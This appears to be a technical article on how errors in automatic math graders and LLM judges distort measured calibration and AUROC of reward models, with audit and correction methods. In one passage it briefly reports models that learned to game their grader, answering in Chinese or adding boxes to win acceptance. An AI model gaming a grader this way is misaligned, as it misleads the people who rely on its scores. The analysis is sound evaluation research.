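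The reported ECE on MATH-500 falls from 0.28 for the weakest language model to 0.10 for the strongest. The floor is proportional to accuracy, so it rises as the models get stronger. If the grader's error rates were similar for all six models, the reward model's calibration improved more than the reported figures suggest.

An experiment on how many solutions to sample is further evidence that the overconfidence is real. Park and colleagues applied the sampling formula from the first section to the reward model's score for each problem, with a target of 99%. With the original scores, the formula chose an average of 1.04 solutions per problem on MATH-500. One solution is enough only if the score is at least 0.99, so nearly every problem must have scored that high, even when Llama-3.2-1B was solving only 23% of them. Grader error could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The experiment may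 exaggerate the overconfidence, though, because process reward models learn to score steps, and here the reward model had to score each problem before the first step.

Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to predict the measured success rates. The ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07, but for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 it fell only from 0.098 to 0.086. If the same grader supplied the training and test labels, the fine-tuned model learned to predict that grader's verdicts, so the floor no longer applies to it. The figures after fine-tuning therefore measure agreement with the grader and can't show how much closer the scores came to the truth.

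On 25,600 responses from the full set of training problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor report an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956 for the judge. The judge's average confidence was 4 to 6 points below the accuracy measured with Math-Verify. Math-Verify's false negatives can't have caused this underconfidence, because they lower the measured accuracy and bring it closer to the judge's confidence. The judge was probably somewhat more underconfident than the figures show.

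The high AUROC limits how much underconfidence grader errors could mask. If error rates were constant, even a perfect ranking couldn't have an AUROC above (PPV + NPV)/2, so the observed 0.956 requires an NPV of at least 0.912, which means at most 8.8% of the rejected answers were correct. If Math-Verify also rejected about 30% of all answers, then b, the share of correct answers it rejected, is below 4%, and the masked underconfidence is below 3 points.

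On the problems the small model usually failed, the judge was overconfident instead, with an average confidence of 0.28 and a reported accuracy of 0.17. Grader errors could explain that gap only if the grader rejected 39% of correct answers.

A more likely explanation is the data used to calibrate the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor emphasize that about a hundred labels are enough, but they fitted the version used as a reward on 1,024 labeled responses from four other language models, of which only 36% were correct. The fit reduces a raw probability of 0.90 to about 0.85. The judge was then overconfident on problems where accuracy was well below 36%, and underconfident on the full set, where accuracy was probably well above 36%. Different graders can't explain the change from overconfidence to underconfidence, since Math-Verify graded both sets.

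**The trained confidence readout.** Before training, the model that Fan and colleagues used stated its confidence as a number, and its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.47. After training, the average was 0.10. Grader error could explain the 0.47 only if the grader rejected about half of all correct answers.

On DeepScaleR, the trained model's ECE of 0.033 is below the floor even for b = 5%, possibly because the model learned to predict the grader's verdicts. Fan and colleagues trained its confidence to match a target that gave equal weight to the verdict on the response and the average verdict on eight responses to the same problem. If b was 5%, a model that predicted these verdicts perfectly would be underconfident by about 4 points on average.

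Another possibility is that Math-Verify made fewer mistakes on these answers than in the tests by Huang and colleagues. When Fan and colleagues kept only the half of the math responses with the highest confidence, the grader accepted 98.6% of them. If error rates are constant, b can't be more than 1.4%, which would make the floor on DeepScaleR only about 0.01. The grader's overall error rate could still be higher if its mistakes fell mostly on low-confidence responses, but that would violate the formula's assumption of constant error rates.

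The trained model's calibration error is largest on the three AIME sets, at 0.13, 0.13 and 0.17. Grading is simplest on these tests because it only requires comparing whole numbers, so most of the error must have other causes. One is the small number of problems. Each set has 30 problems with eight responses each, and the ECE calculation divides these 240 responses into ten groups. A group may contain responses to only a few different problems, so its observed accuracy can differ from its confidence by 10 points or more by chance.

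## What if grader errors depend on the answer or on the confidence?

When a grader's error rates vary with confidence, a test can rank the worse of two reward models first. The last section's formulas rule this out for AUROC only if the grader rejects the same share of correct answers at every confidence level. Real graders reject some kinds of correct answer far more often than others, and a reward model's confidence can also depend on the kind of answer.

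Let a(c) and b(c) be the grader's error rates among responses with confidence c. A calibrated model then shows a gap between observed accuracy and confidence of

a(c) − (a(c) + b(c))c.

The graph of this gap against confidence is a straight line if the error rates are constant, but it can have almost any shape if they vary.

### The same number of errors in different places

The calibrated model in the last section gave 500 responses a confidence of 0.95, 300 a confidence of 0.6 and 200 a confidence of 0.2. Suppose the grader accepts no wrong answers and rejects 14% of the correct ones overall. The table shows what happens when those rejections are distributed differently among the responses.

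| Rejected correct answers | b at 0.95 | b at 0.6 | b at 0.2 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Spread evenly | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Mostly at low confidence | 5% | 30% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Mostly at high confidence | 18% | 6% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The ECE is the same in the last three rows. When a is 0, a calibrated model's ECE is the share of all responses that are correct but rejected, regardless of which responses those are. The overall b is therefore enough to calculate the ECE floor.

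It isn't enough for the other two measures. If the grader mostly rejects answers to which the reward model gave low confidence, the measured AUROC equals its true value of 0.86, even though 98 verdicts are wrong. If the grader mostly rejects high-confidence answers, the AUROC falls to 0.73.

### How the better model can lose

Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and plainly written, 100 are correct but in a form the grader rejects, and 300 are wrong. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.98 to every correct answer and 0.02 to every wrong one. Model B assigns 0.98 only to the 600 correct, plainly written answers and 0.02 to all the others.

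| Measure | A, against the truth | B, against the truth | A, against the grader | B, against the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0004 | 0.0964 | 0.0964 | 0.0004 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Each answer adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors when the model's prediction matches the outcome, and 0.98² = 0.9604 when it doesn't. Model A's predictions match the truth on all 1,000 answers, so its true Brier score is 0.0004. Model B's are wrong on 100, so its true score is (900 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.9604)/1,000 = 0.0964. The grader's verdicts match B's predictions on every answer and differ from A's on the same 100, so under the grader A scores 0.0964 and B scores 0.0004.

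Model B could be much worse and still score better than A. If it also gave 0.98 to 90 of the wrong answers, its true Brier score would be 0.18, but its score computed from the grader's labels would be 0.087, compared with A's 0.096.

The constant-rate formula is exactly right for model A. The grader's PPV is 1 and its NPV is 300/400 = 0.75, so for A's true AUROC of 1 the formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. For model B it predicts 0.82, but the measured value is 1. The grader's errors are independent of model A's confidence in a correct answer because that confidence doesn't depend on how the answer is written, whereas model B's confidence depends only on how the answer is written. Whether the constant-rate assumption holds therefore depends on the reward model as well as the grader, and it can hold for some models in a test and fail for others.

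### Training and testing on one grader

A developer can produce model B unintentionally by training a reward model on the same grader's labels, because the model learns to predict the grader's verdicts. If the 100 rejected answers share a visible feature, such as a missing box or an answer written in words, the model will give solutions with that feature a confidence near 0, however good the mathematics is.

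If the reward model can't distinguish the 100 answers from the other 600, its best output for all 700 is the share that the grader accepts, 600/700 or about 0.86. It behaves like model B only to the extent that it can predict which answers the grader will reject. It may be able to do this without seeing the reference answer. If a dataset's reference answers are nearly always exact fractions, a model can learn from the labels that the grader usually rejects solutions ending in 0.67.

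Language models learn such patterns when they train on a grader's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that started answering in Chinese because its grader rejected answers in English, and models that learned to add a box so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Those models were writing solutions rather than scoring them, but they trained on the same kind of signal.

Testing on new problems, the usual protection against a model that has memorized its training data, doesn't help here. The grader rejects the same forms of answer on the new problems, so Model B would again get a nearly perfect score.

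### Length as a shared bias

The clearest published evidence that rankings of confidence measures depend on the grader comes from general question answering. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* tested eight measures of a language model's confidence in its answers, using seven graders, four models and four sets of factual questions. Changing only the grader changed which measure ranked first.

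The paper traces much of this to answer length. One common confidence measure is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9 and a six-token answer gets 0.53. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower confidence, whether or not they are correct.

Some graders penalize length too. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference share. Its precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the response, its recall is the same length divided by the length of the reference, and its F1 score combines the two. If the reference is "Paris" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris", the precision is 1/6, the recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.29. Many studies count a response as correct if its F1 score is above 0.5,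 so they would mark this response wrong, while "Paris" alone would get a perfect score.

When the grader and the confidence measure both penalize long answers, they agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. The paper included answer length as a baseline. This baseline was competitive when the grader compared words or used a general measure of similarity in meaning, but came last when the grader was an LLM judge.

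Four people also labeled each of 450 answers. LLM judges agreed with these labels best, and the paper recommends them for these tests. But it warns that if the same language model produces both the confidence and the verdicts, the errors in the two are likely to be correlated, which could make the confidence look better than it is. The recall version of ROUGE-L does not depend on response length, but a model could raise its score by listing several answers.

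The paper also trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, using labels from either an LLM judge or ROUGE-L. They were among the measures whose relative performance changed most between graders. We would expect this if each classifier had partly learned the errors of the grader that labeled its training data, but the paper attributes the changes to shared biases in general and doesn't isolate the effect of the training labels.

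### What "unbiased" means for AUROC

The paper's appendix confirms the last section's interpretation of "noisy but unbiased". When grader errors are independent of confidence, they bias the measured AUROC toward 0.5 but don't change how the confidence measures rank, except by chance.

The appendix also defines two familiar terms in an unusual way. Its "true positive rate" is the share of accepted answers that are correct, usually called precision or PPV, and its "true negative rate" is the NPV. With those definitions, its result matches the last section's formula, with the factor PPV + NPV − 1. Using the ordinary rates instead would give the wrong correction. In the last section's example with 700 correct answers and b = 14%, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.80, but the ordinary rates would give 0.84.

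The appendix shows that grader errors that depend on confidence can move AUROC in either direction. The measured value is too high when the grader tends to wrongly accept high-confidence answers and wrongly reject low-confidence ones, as with Model B, whose AUROC rises from 0.93 to 1. It is too low in the opposite case.

### Why the best measures lose the most

Few researchers check whether their graders have this problem. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on confidence in text generation, published from 2020 to early 2026. Of these, 61 used an automatic grader, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) compared its verdicts with human ones. The most common performance measure was AUROC, used in about 60% of the papers.

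Ilia and Aziz then ran their own comparison on short factual questions. They labeled answers from four language models by hand, calculated the AUROC of seven confidence measures, and repeated the calculation with labels from a range of automatic graders. They classed the graders as good, medium or bad by their F1 scores against the human labels, with boundaries at 0.7 and 0.3. The table averages their results over twelve combinations of model and question set (eleven for the medium graders).

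| Confidence measure, ranked by human labels | AUROC with human labels | Change with good graders | Change with medium graders | Change with bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

The best measures lose the most AUROC. Constant error rates would produce some of this, because they shrink every AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so a measure that starts farther from 0.5 loses more. Ilia and Aziz present the pattern as a new finding about how errors interact with confidence. But with good graders, the best measure lost about 14% of its distance from 0.5 and the fourth lost about 15%, which is very close to the equal proportions that constant error rates would produce.

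Constant error rates can't explain the other columns. They would never move a measure's AUROC away from 0.5, yet the worst measures improved with medium and bad graders. With bad graders, the average AUROC was about 0.70 for the worst measures and 0.65 for the best. In one combination, the worst measure rose from 0.67 to 0.96 and ranked first with most of the bad graders.

In another combination, the best measure fell from 0.79 to 0.42, below chance. Constant errors could cause this drop only if a grader's verdicts were so poor that PPV + NPV was less than 1, and then every measure would have crossed to the other side of 0.5. But the fourth-ranked and worst measures stayed above 0.5 on average, and both improved.

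Some of the changes are probably due to chance. Each combination had only about 100 labeled answers, and a strict grader may have accepted very few of them. The measure that scores best of seven on a small sample also tends to have been lucky, so its score would probably fall under any new set of labels. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the worst measure improved with bad graders in nine of the twelve combinations.

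A grader's F1 score only roughly predicted how well it reproduced the ranking of confidence measures that human labels gave. Even graders with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 varied considerably. F1 counts a grader's errors without regard to the confidence of the answers they affect. In Ilia and Aziz's plots, a version of ROUGE-L seemed to distort the evaluation of confidence stated in words more, while a GPT-5.4 mini judge of similar quality seemed to distort the evaluation of whole-answer probability more. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should validate a grader by checking whether it ranks confidence measures as human labels do, and not only by its accuracy.

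### What carries over to mathematics

The reasoning about shared biases applies to any subject, but the effects probably differ in size between subjects. The worst graders in these studies compared whole sentences word by word. Math graders first extract a short answer, so most of the response's length isn't part of the comparison. On MATH, Math-Verify has precision above 99% and recall of about 95%, for an F1 score of about 0.97. This puts it among the good graders, for which constant error rates described the average changes well. Math-Verify is much less accurate on matrices, sets and sentences, so the results for medium graders may be a better guide for those answers.

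The paper's advice to use LLM judges may not apply in other settings either. On MATH-500, the judge that Cai and colleagues tested made far more mistakes than their rule-based grader.

In mathematics, problem difficulty is the most likely reason for grader errors to vary with confidence. Hard problems tend to have complicated answers, which graders reject more often, and a reward model is usually less confident about solutions to hard problems. Suppose a reward model gives a confidence of 0.9 to all 500 responses to easy problems, of which 450 are correct, and 0.3 to all 500 responses to hard ones, of which 150 are correct. The model is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81.

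Now suppose the grader rejects 5% of the correct answers to easy problems and 12% of those to hard ones, the rates Huang and colleagues found for Math-Verify on MATH and Skywork-OR1. The measured AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.78 if the same number of errors were spread evenly. In this example, grader errors lower the measured AUROC less when they are more common on hard problems, but only by about 2 points.

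The effect is larger if the labels come from a language model that has no reference answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With those rates, the reward model in the example would have a measured AUROC of 0.87, above its true 0.81.

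The rejections happened partly because the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the response with their own answer. In a sample of hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own reasoning. A grader with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, so these rates don't apply to it. For math problems, Zhou and colleagues labeled responses as correct or incorrect using Math-Verify, with an LLM judge as a backup. Some of the judges' supposed mistakes on hard problems may therefore be errors in the labels.

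The judges' other error, accepting wrong solutions, depended on which model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, while strong models can reason consistently from one early mistake to a wrong answer. A reward model may also assign high confidence to these consistent but wrong solutions. If a judge like this supplied the labels, the test would count that misplaced confidence as justified.

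### Errors shared by responses to one problem

Many tests sample several responses to each problem, and a grader can make the same mistake on all of them, for instance when its parser corrupts the reference answer.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this kind of clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses, each group written by a small Qwen model for one math problem. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.530, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that all eight responses share the same result. For k responses with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent responses is

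k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The effective sample size here is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70, so eight responses provide about as much information about the grader's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

The correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.69 for square roots and 0.66 for intervals and ordered pairs, but close to 0 for answers with units. Responses to the same problem may differ in whether they include the unit, while nearly all responses to a problem whose answer is an interval will give an interval.

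Part of the 0.530 correlation may come from problem difficulty rather than grader error. Xin warns that the calculation doesn't separate shared answer forms from shared difficulty. It also uses rule-based graders' verdicts, with no human labels to show which were wrong. If ordinary wrong answers count as errors, the correlation will be high simply because a small model tends to fail a hard problem on all eight attempts.

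Clustering alone doesn't change the average error rates or the expected distortion, but it makes any one test less reliable. Suppose the true b is 10% and someone estimates it from 800 correct responses, eight for each of 100 problems. If the errors were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. With a correlation of 0.53 within each problem, the responses give only as much information as 170 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.3 points. Calibration tests are affected too. If the grader rejects eight confident and correct responses because it parsed one reference answer badly, those rejections can look like eight separate cases of overconfidence.

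### Judges that share mistakes

Adding judges helps less than expected because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

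The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same quality.

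Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on these pairs. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much, since their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, with one exception. That method was unstable: it recovered more on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

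Judging whether one sentence implies another is a much vaguer task than comparing two math answers, and people often disagree about it. But vagueness can't fully explain the overlap in the judges' errors, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, they were equivalent to only 2.0. Nobody has shown that the same figures hold for math answers with a reference, where the errors should at least be rarer.

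A reward model is usually a language model too, and it may make the same mistakes as the judges. If several judges and the reward model all accept the same wrong answer, the test counts the reward model's confidence in that answer as justified, and the judges' agreement makes this result look reliable.

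## How can grader error be measured and corrected for?

The most direct way to measure a grader's error rates is for people to check a sample of its verdicts. Audits built on rewritten answers, such as Xin's, take less work, but they don't measure how often real responses contain each variation. Once we know a and b, we can invert the earlier formulas to estimate what a perfect grader would have reported.

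### Sampling both kinds of verdict

An audit has to sample both accepted and rejected answers. Reading only the rejections gives a good estimate of the share of correct answers rejected (b) but leaves the share of wrong answers accepted (a) unknown. Suppose a grader accepts 520 of 1,000 responses, and an auditor finds 84 correct answers among the 480 rejections. If all 520 accepted answers are correct, then b = 84/604 = 13.9% and a = 0. If 40 of them are wrong, then b = 84/564 = 14.9%, but a = 40/436 = 9.2%.

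Rechecking only the answers on which two graders disagree can bias the estimates of their error rates. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says it is typically not recommended because of this bias. Suppose two graders each reject 140 of 1,000 correct answers, including 100 that both reject. They disagree on only 80 correct answers. Someone who rechecks those 80 and counts the 100 that both rejected as wrong will conclude that each grader rejected 40 of 900 correct answers, or 4.4%, when the true rate is 14%.

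Error rates also depend on which answers reach a grader. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) studied cancer screening in which people get a second test only if the first is negative, so the second test's measured accuracy applies only to those people. Similarly, the measured accuracy of the LLM judge in a hybrid grader applies only to the answers that reach it.

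### How many answers to check

If 1% of a grader's acceptances were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if we check 300 randomly chosen acceptances and find no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all acceptances are wrong. More generally, if we find no mistakes in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

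This limit applies to the share of acceptances that are wrong, not to a, which can be much higher when most responses are correct.

The 300 answers should also come from 300 different problems, because a grader often makes the same mistake on every response to a problem. For example, experts in *VeRA* (2026) found no errors in 209 new variants of competition problems or in their answers. If the variants are independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But variants from one family share the program that calculates their answers, and counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

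Estimating b takes more work if the auditor samples from all responses. Measuring a b of 14% to within 3 points requires about 510 correct answers, which means reading about 860 responses if 60% are correct. Sampling only from the rejections would require reading about 290 responses, as long as nearly all the acceptances are right. An audit of 300 acceptances and 300 rejections is therefore reasonable for many tests.

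*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a smaller audit of an automatic grader for scientific tasks done in a computer terminal. Two people judged 200 blinded cases, half of them expected to be valid, and agreed on 96% before resolving their differences. The grader wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two, which is 2% of the invalid cases and 2% of the valid ones. With only about 100 cases of each kind, either true rate could be as high as 7%. The mistakes mostly involved numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence.

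That audit deliberately included some riskier tasks. Oversampling difficult cases is a good way to find errors, but the auditor then has to weight the results by how common such cases are in the full test. Otherwise the estimated error rates will be too high.

### Reading the confident rejections

A test of confidence can often use an audit that takes much less work. In the earlier example of a calibrated model, the grader had a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, and most of the false overconfidence came from the 500 responses at a confidence of 0.95. The table shows what an auditor would find by reading the rejected responses at each confidence level.

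| Confidence | Responses | Rejected | Rejected but correct | Share of rejections that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 91 | 66 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 144 | 25 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 164 | 6 | 3% |

Of the 500 responses with a confidence of 0.95, the grader accepts 409 and rejects 91. Of the rejected responses, 66 are correct, and counting them raises accuracy from 0.82 to 0.95, which removes the apparent 13-point gap between confidence and accuracy. These 91 responses are less than a quarter of all the rejections, but reading them and correcting their grades reduces the measured ECE from 0.094 to about 0.03.

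The audit also works if the model really is overconfident. If only 425 of the 500 answers were correct, the grader would reject about 134. The reader would find about 60 of these correct and 74 wrong, which puts the group's accuracy at about 85%.

Reading only the responses that the reward model was confident in and the grader rejected can make the reward model look better but never worse, as with selective rechecking of answer keys. Auditors should also read a sample of the 409 accepted responses, which could reveal wrong answers that the grader missed. Mixing in some low-confidence responses and hiding the confidence scores and verdicts would help keep auditors from knowing which answers the reward model favored.

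The partly corrected verdicts aren't suitable for every measure. In this example, they give an AUROC of 0.865, slightly above the true 0.857, because the grader's remaining mistakes are all on answers with lower confidence. To compare two reward models, the auditor should read every rejected answer that either model scored with high confidence, and use the corrected verdicts for both.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

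In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a grader, it reverses the formula for reported accuracy:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − a) / J.

With a reported accuracy of 0.52, a = 0.01 and b = 0.14, this gives 0.51/0.85 = 0.60.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for LLM judges and give a confidence interval for the result. Let p be the reported accuracy on n graded responses and θ the corrected accuracy. If people have labeled m₁ correct answers to estimate b and m₀ wrong ones to estimate a, the variance of θ is approximately

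[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² b(1 − b)/m₁] / J².

The three terms in the brackets represent the uncertainty in p, a and b. For the example above, with 1,000 graded responses and 100 labeled answers of each kind, the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.06. Most of the uncertainty comes from b. Labeling 40 wrong answers and 160 correct ones instead narrows the interval slightly, to ± 0.055. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

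In their simulations of a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 labels, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

### Correcting the ECE

Hanada and Futami apply the same idea to calibration. Their noise-corrected ECE replaces each verdict V (1 or 0) with

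(V − a) / J.

In the example, an acceptance becomes 0.99/0.85 = 1.165 and a rejection becomes −0.01/0.85 = −0.012. Neither value makes sense as a label for one answer, but their average over a large group equals the true accuracy. In the group with confidence 0.95, the correction raises the observed accuracy from 0.8175 to (0.8175 − 0.01)/0.85 = 0.95. The other two groups rise from 0.52 to 0.6 and from 0.18 to 0.2, so the corrected ECE is 0.

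The correction also works for the Brier score if we write the squared error as c² + (1 − 2c)V before replacing V. For AUROC, we can reverse the earlier formula by dividing the observed AUROC's distance from 0.5 by PPV + NPV − 1. In the example, PPV is 0.995 and NPV is 0.756, so an observed AUROC of 0.768 becomes 0.5 + 0.268/0.751 = 0.857, which is the true value.

These corrections depend on accurate error rates. Suppose b is assumed to be 0.10 but is really 0.14. J then appears to be 0.89, and the corrected accuracy at confidence 0.95 is 0.8075/0.89 = 0.907, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by 4 points. Its corrected ECE is 0.03, which is better than the uncorrected 0.094 but should be 0. If the assumed b is too high, at 0.18, the corrected accuracy is 0.997 and the model looks underconfident.

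Hanada and Futami's formula for this bias shows which rate matters most at each confidence level. If the true accuracy of a group is m, the assumed rates are a′ and b′, and J′ = 1 − a′ − b′, the corrected accuracy is off by

[(1 − m)(a − a′) + m(b′ − b)] / J′.

When confidence is high (m = 0.95), an error in b has 19 times the effect of an equal error in a, but at low confidence the error in a has the larger effect.

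Even with the correct error rates, the corrected ECE of a calibrated model is usually above 0, because chance differences in each group add to it whether they are positive or negative. In simulations with 8,000 examples and three annotators, Hanada and Futami found an average error of 0.013 for a calibrated model when they used all the data both to estimate the error rates and to calculate the ECE. Using half the data for each raised the average error to 0.020.

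Correcting for grader error can also help when adjusting a model's confidence to fit graded data. On income data with simulated annotator errors, models had an average ECE of 0.066 against the true labels. Platt scaling raised it to 0.123 when fitted to the uncorrected labels, but lowered it to 0.024 when fitted to corrected ones. But on a medical dataset, temperature scaling, a simpler method, increased ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 even with corrected labels.

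### Estimating error rates without labels

A single grader's verdicts aren't enough to determine its error rates, however many verdicts there are. Hanada and Futami give an example in which the grader accepts a share 0.35 + 0.3c of the responses at confidence c. The grader would accept the same share whether the error rates a and b were both 0.2 and the model's true ECE were 0.125, or a and b were both 0.1 and the true ECE were 0.156.

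Two graders can provide enough information if the responses include a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group with different true accuracies. The six unknowns are a and b for each grader and the true accuracy of each group. We can also observe six shares, because in each group we can count how often the first grader accepts, how often the second does, and how often both do. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter introduced this method for medical tests in 1980.

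Suppose the two graders accept these shares of the responses:

| Group | Grader 1 accepts | Grader 2 accepts | Both accept | Both, minus the product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.775 | 0.815 | 0.6967 | 0.0650 |
| Low confidence | 0.265 | 0.305 | 0.2326 | 0.1517 |

The last column shows how much more often the graders accept the same answer than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. If their errors are independent, this extra agreement comes only from both graders responding to whether the answer is correct. We can then find the error rates in four steps:

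1. Both graders' acceptance rates rise by 0.51 from the low-confidence group to the high-confidence one, so they have the same J. If the rises were different, we would first divide the last column by the ratio of grader 2's rise to grader 1's.
2. In each group, add the square of grader 1's acceptance rate to the last column. This gives 0.6657 and 0.2220.
3. These two sums lie on a straight line when plotted against grader 1's acceptance rate. Its slope is (0.6657 − 0.2220)/0.51 = 0.87, which equals a + (1 − b) for grader 1. The line crosses the vertical axis at −0.0086, so the product a(1 − b) is 0.0086.
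4. The two numbers with a sum of 0.87 and a product of 0.0086 are 0.01 and 0.86. Grader 1 therefore has a = 0.01 and b = 0.14.

Grader 2's acceptance rate is 0.04 higher in both groups, so it has a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. The groups' true accuracies are (0.775 − 0.01)/0.85 = 0.9 and (0.265 − 0.01)/0.85 = 0.3. With three or more independent graders, the verdicts are enough without confidence groups.

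### When graders share mistakes

The calculation assumes that the two graders' errors are independent. With b = 14% for grader 1 and b = 10% for grader 2, both would reject 1.4% of correct answers. Suppose they both reject 8% instead, perhaps because neither can read a certain format. The same four steps would then give b = 6% for grader 1 and b = 2% for grader 2. The method would count most of the correct answers that both graders reject as wrong, and it would estimate the high-confidence group's accuracy as 0.82 instead of 0.9.

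Graders with a common origin are likely to break this assumption. The Qwen and DeepSeek graders belong to the same family, and many graders rely on SymPy or look for the last box. Those that look for the box will all fail when it is missing. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) make the same point about medical tests that share a mechanism in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. In their simulations of five tests on 500 people, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates. They recommend a model that allows for dependence even when researchers aren't sure there is any, because it reduces precision only slightly.

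Two graders that work differently are a better choice. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* considers independence reasonable for two cattle tests because one detects antibodies and the other detects the bacterium's DNA. A symbolic grader and an LLM judge come closer to independence than two symbolic graders do, but both usually depend on the same answer key. If the key is wrong, they make the same mistake, so the method estimates how well they match the key rather than the truth.

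Using several LLM judges doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Kohli, 2026), ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the shared errors.

The method also assumes that each grader has the same error rates in both confidence groups. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* considers a similar assumption for a tuberculosis test in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. Assuming equal rates would reduce the number of samples needed from about 80,000 to 40,000. But if the rates differed, the estimates for the two groups would be biased in opposite directions. Judging by those sample sizes, a method without human labels may also need a very large test.

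### Where correction fails

Dividing by J removes bias but also magnifies random error. The variance of a corrected accuracy is proportional to 1/J², so matching the precision of a perfect grader takes roughly four times as much data when J = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as much when J = 0.85.

A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may also not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's.

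Gemma was more accurate by 0.048, but by the judge's raw verdicts it was less accurate by 0.127. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased the error, making Gemma appear less accurate by 0.330, with a 95% interval of 0.194 to 0.493. Using separate rates for each model gave an estimated difference near zero, but the interval, from −0.635 to 0.528, was too wide to be useful.

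Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a sign that shared correction isn't safe. Shared correction may still be unsafe when there is no clear difference. On math questions, the interval for the difference in J included 0 and the models were almost equally accurate, yet shared correction put Gemma behind by 0.089.

Most math graders have a much higher J than this judge, so they would magnify such errors less. But their error rates vary with the model being graded. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs.

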